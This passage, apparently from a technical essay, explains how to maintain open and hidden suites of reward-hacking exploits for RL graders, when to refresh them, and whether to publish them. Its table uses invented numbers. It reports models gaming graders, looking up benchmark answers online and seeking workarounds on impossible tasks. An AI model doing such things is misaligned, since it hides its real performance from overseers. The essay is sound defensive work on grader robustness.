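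Keeping a small archive can reduce the testing needed. Jaśkowski and Krawiec gave each method one million tests in an artificial number game. COSA's small archive left more of those tests for new candidates. In the hardest version of the game, it completed an average of 706 generations, compared with 345 for IPCA and between 41 and 105 for three versions of LAPCA. COSA also produced the best solutions. The researchers chose a game in which algorithms easily neglect some skills, and they don't know how well the result carries over to practical problems.

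A small archive can also lose a test that is needed later. De Jong shows that this can happen to any archive that keeps a fixed number of ranked layers, however many it has. A developer should therefore skip entries in some runs rather than delete them. Every run can include the hidden suite, the hardest entries in each class and a random sample of the rest. The full suite should run before each release.

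Random sampling has a precedent in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014), which tests each individual against ten opponents drawn from the hall of fame. If a developer samples 10% of the older entries in each run, each run has a 10% chance of catching a regression that affects only one of them. If the regression affects 20 variants in one class, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one.

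### When to refresh

A developer who only reruns stored exploits can keep improving a grader against them without improving it against new ones. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* distinguishes progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents. For a grader, these correspond to blocking the latest exploit, everything in the suite and exploits that nobody has found yet.

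Evidence is mixed on whether getting better against past opponents leads to general progress. Simione and Nolfi cite a 1998 experiment in which robots evolved against a hall of fame got better at beating the archived opponents but were less effective overall than robots evolved without the archive. In the 2025 comparison, all four methods, including a hall of fame, led to general progress in the long run. That hall of fame version tested robots against ten random members instead of the whole archive and used a different evolutionary algorithm. Either difference might explain the better result. The best method was again one that used held-back opponents to reject narrow improvements.

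A new model is the clearest reason to refresh a suite, because it may find exploits that its predecessors couldn't. A fixed schedule is useful for periods without a new model. The schedule should depend on how quickly the developer adds tasks. Anthropic's backlog grew because it was producing environments faster than it could review them.

Developers can also set a limit on how often fresh attacks succeed against a grader that passes the open suite. For example, a developer with a 5% limit might run 100 independent attacks per check and refresh the suite after two or more successes. A grader with a true rate of 5% would then trigger a refresh about 96% of the time, and a grader with a true rate of 1% would trigger one about 26% of the time. Some unnecessary refreshes are probably worth accepting, because an exploit that gets into training can do far more harm.

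### Renewing the honest solutions

New models also find new honest solutions that a grader may reject, as one version of the KernelBench grader did with most of Opus's programs. Each refresh should therefore add honest attempts from the newest model.

Xiaomi's review process is a practical way to collect exploits and honest solutions for the suite. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then receives the task, the tests, the reference solution and the full record of all four attempts. It works out what a correct solution requires and compares its judgement of each attempt with the grader's. If the auditor judges a rejected attempt to be correct, the tests may be too strict, and the attempt is a candidate for the set of honest solutions. If it judges an accepted attempt to be wrong, the attempt may be an exploit or an honest mistake that the tests missed. The auditor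 can be wrong, so somebody should confirm its verdict before adding the attempt to the suite.

For tasks with a reference patch, Xiaomi also runs the tests eight times to check that the results stay the same. Without this check, a random failure of a stored solution could look like damage from a repair.

Old honest solutions also need maintenance, because changing a task may make some of them incorrect. Anthropic tells outside evaluators to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. Checking that an honest solution still passes is a good way to confirm this after a task or its environment changes.

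### Should developers publish their exploits?

Other people had published 15 exploit strategies, so Zhong and colleagues could test their KernelBench repairs against them. Open collections such as *Terminal Wrench* and audit tools such as BenchJack let developers check their graders without first finding every exploit themselves.

Publishing exploits risks putting them in training data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers wrote artificial documents about reward hacking and mixed them into a model's training data. The model learned the exploits even though the documents made up only 1% of the mix. The experiment shows that models can learn exploits this way, but it doesn't show how often they would, because a few public datasets would make up far less than 1% of an ordinary training run.

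A model may also generalize beyond the published examples, as two models did after EleutherAI fine-tuned them on known exploits. Without being asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in less than 5%. Fine-tuning directly on exploits is likely to have a much stronger effect than training on documents about them mixed in with billions of others.

Software security has a standard compromise called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, then publishes it once a fix is available or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero has long given vendors 90 days. The deadline pressures the vendor to act, and users learn from the publication why they need the update.

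This is harder with graders. A benchmark's maintainers may fix their own copy, but other companies may still be using older or modified copies, as Cursor was with SWE-bench, and whoever found the exploit may not know about them. There is also no established central register like the CVE list. NIST lists cheating discovered separately by METR, by Scale AI and by users of SWE-bench. Scale AI, for example, found models looking up benchmark answers online, and their scores fell by about 15% when it blocked the site that hosted many of the answers. A developer has to follow many organisations to learn of such discoveries.

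Publishing written descriptions while keeping the recordings private would help other developers run hinted attacks. It wouldn't remove the risk, because the documents in Anthropic's experiment were also written descriptions. Publishers can add a unique marker that lets AI developers filter the material out of their training data, but this works only if developers filter for it.

It makes sense to be more open about exploits that current models already find easily, because a policy gains little from reading about them and other developers need to block them soon. The case for restricting access is stronger for exploits that people devised and models haven't yet used. The eight Terminal Bench strategies would have been an example before they became public. In both cases, the maintainers should hear about the exploits first.

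### A refresh cycle for one grader

Suppose a developer wants to refresh the grader for a set of coding tasks on 1 December and has 240 confirmed exploits (the numbers are invented). The 200 found before 1 October form the open suite, and the 40 found since then form the hidden suite. As in retrospective antivirus tests, splitting by date means the repairs can't have been designed around the newer exploits.

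1. **Check the split.** Variants that the developer made from an older exploit go into the open suite, whatever their date. If a language model will do the repairs, the hidden exploits must not have been public before its training data ended, or it may already know them.
2. **Test the current grader.** It still rewards 30 of the older exploits and all 40 newer ones, and it accepts 96 of 100 honest solutions.
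3. **Repair it using only the open suite.** The repairers can see the 200 older exploits and the honest solutions. They continue until every older exploit fails and the grader still accepts nearly all of the honest work.
4. **Score it once on the hidden suite.** The repairers don't see the individual results until they have finished this version.

| Test set | Size | Before repair | After repair |
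|---|---|---|---|
| Older exploits blocked | 200 | 170 | 200 |
| Newer exploits in known classes blocked | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Newer exploits in new classes blocked | 25 | 0 | 17 |
| Honest solutions accepted | 100 | 96 | 95 |

The repaired grader blocks every exploit in the open suite, but nine of the 40 hidden exploits (22.5%) still work. If the 40 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 38%. Eight of the nine are in new classes, so the repairs worked well on familiar weaknesses and less well on new ones. If the developer had put all 240 exploits in the open suite, the repairers could have blocked every one without learning how well their repairs worked on exploits they hadn't seen.

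The developer now moves all 40 newer exploits into the open suite, and the repairers fix the remaining nine. They rerun the full suite and the honest solutions, adding some new solutions from the latest model. That model then makes 100 fresh attacks on the finished grader, because the last repairs may have introduced new weaknesses. If only one attack succeeds, the repairers treat it as an ordinary bug, but two or more successes start another full round.

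Holding back working exploits is safe only while nobody is training with the grader. If the policy starts using one during a training run, the developer should withdraw the affected tasks or, like Xiaomi, set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero. The 40 exploits from this cycle can still catch regressions, but the next hidden suite has to use exploits found after 1 December.
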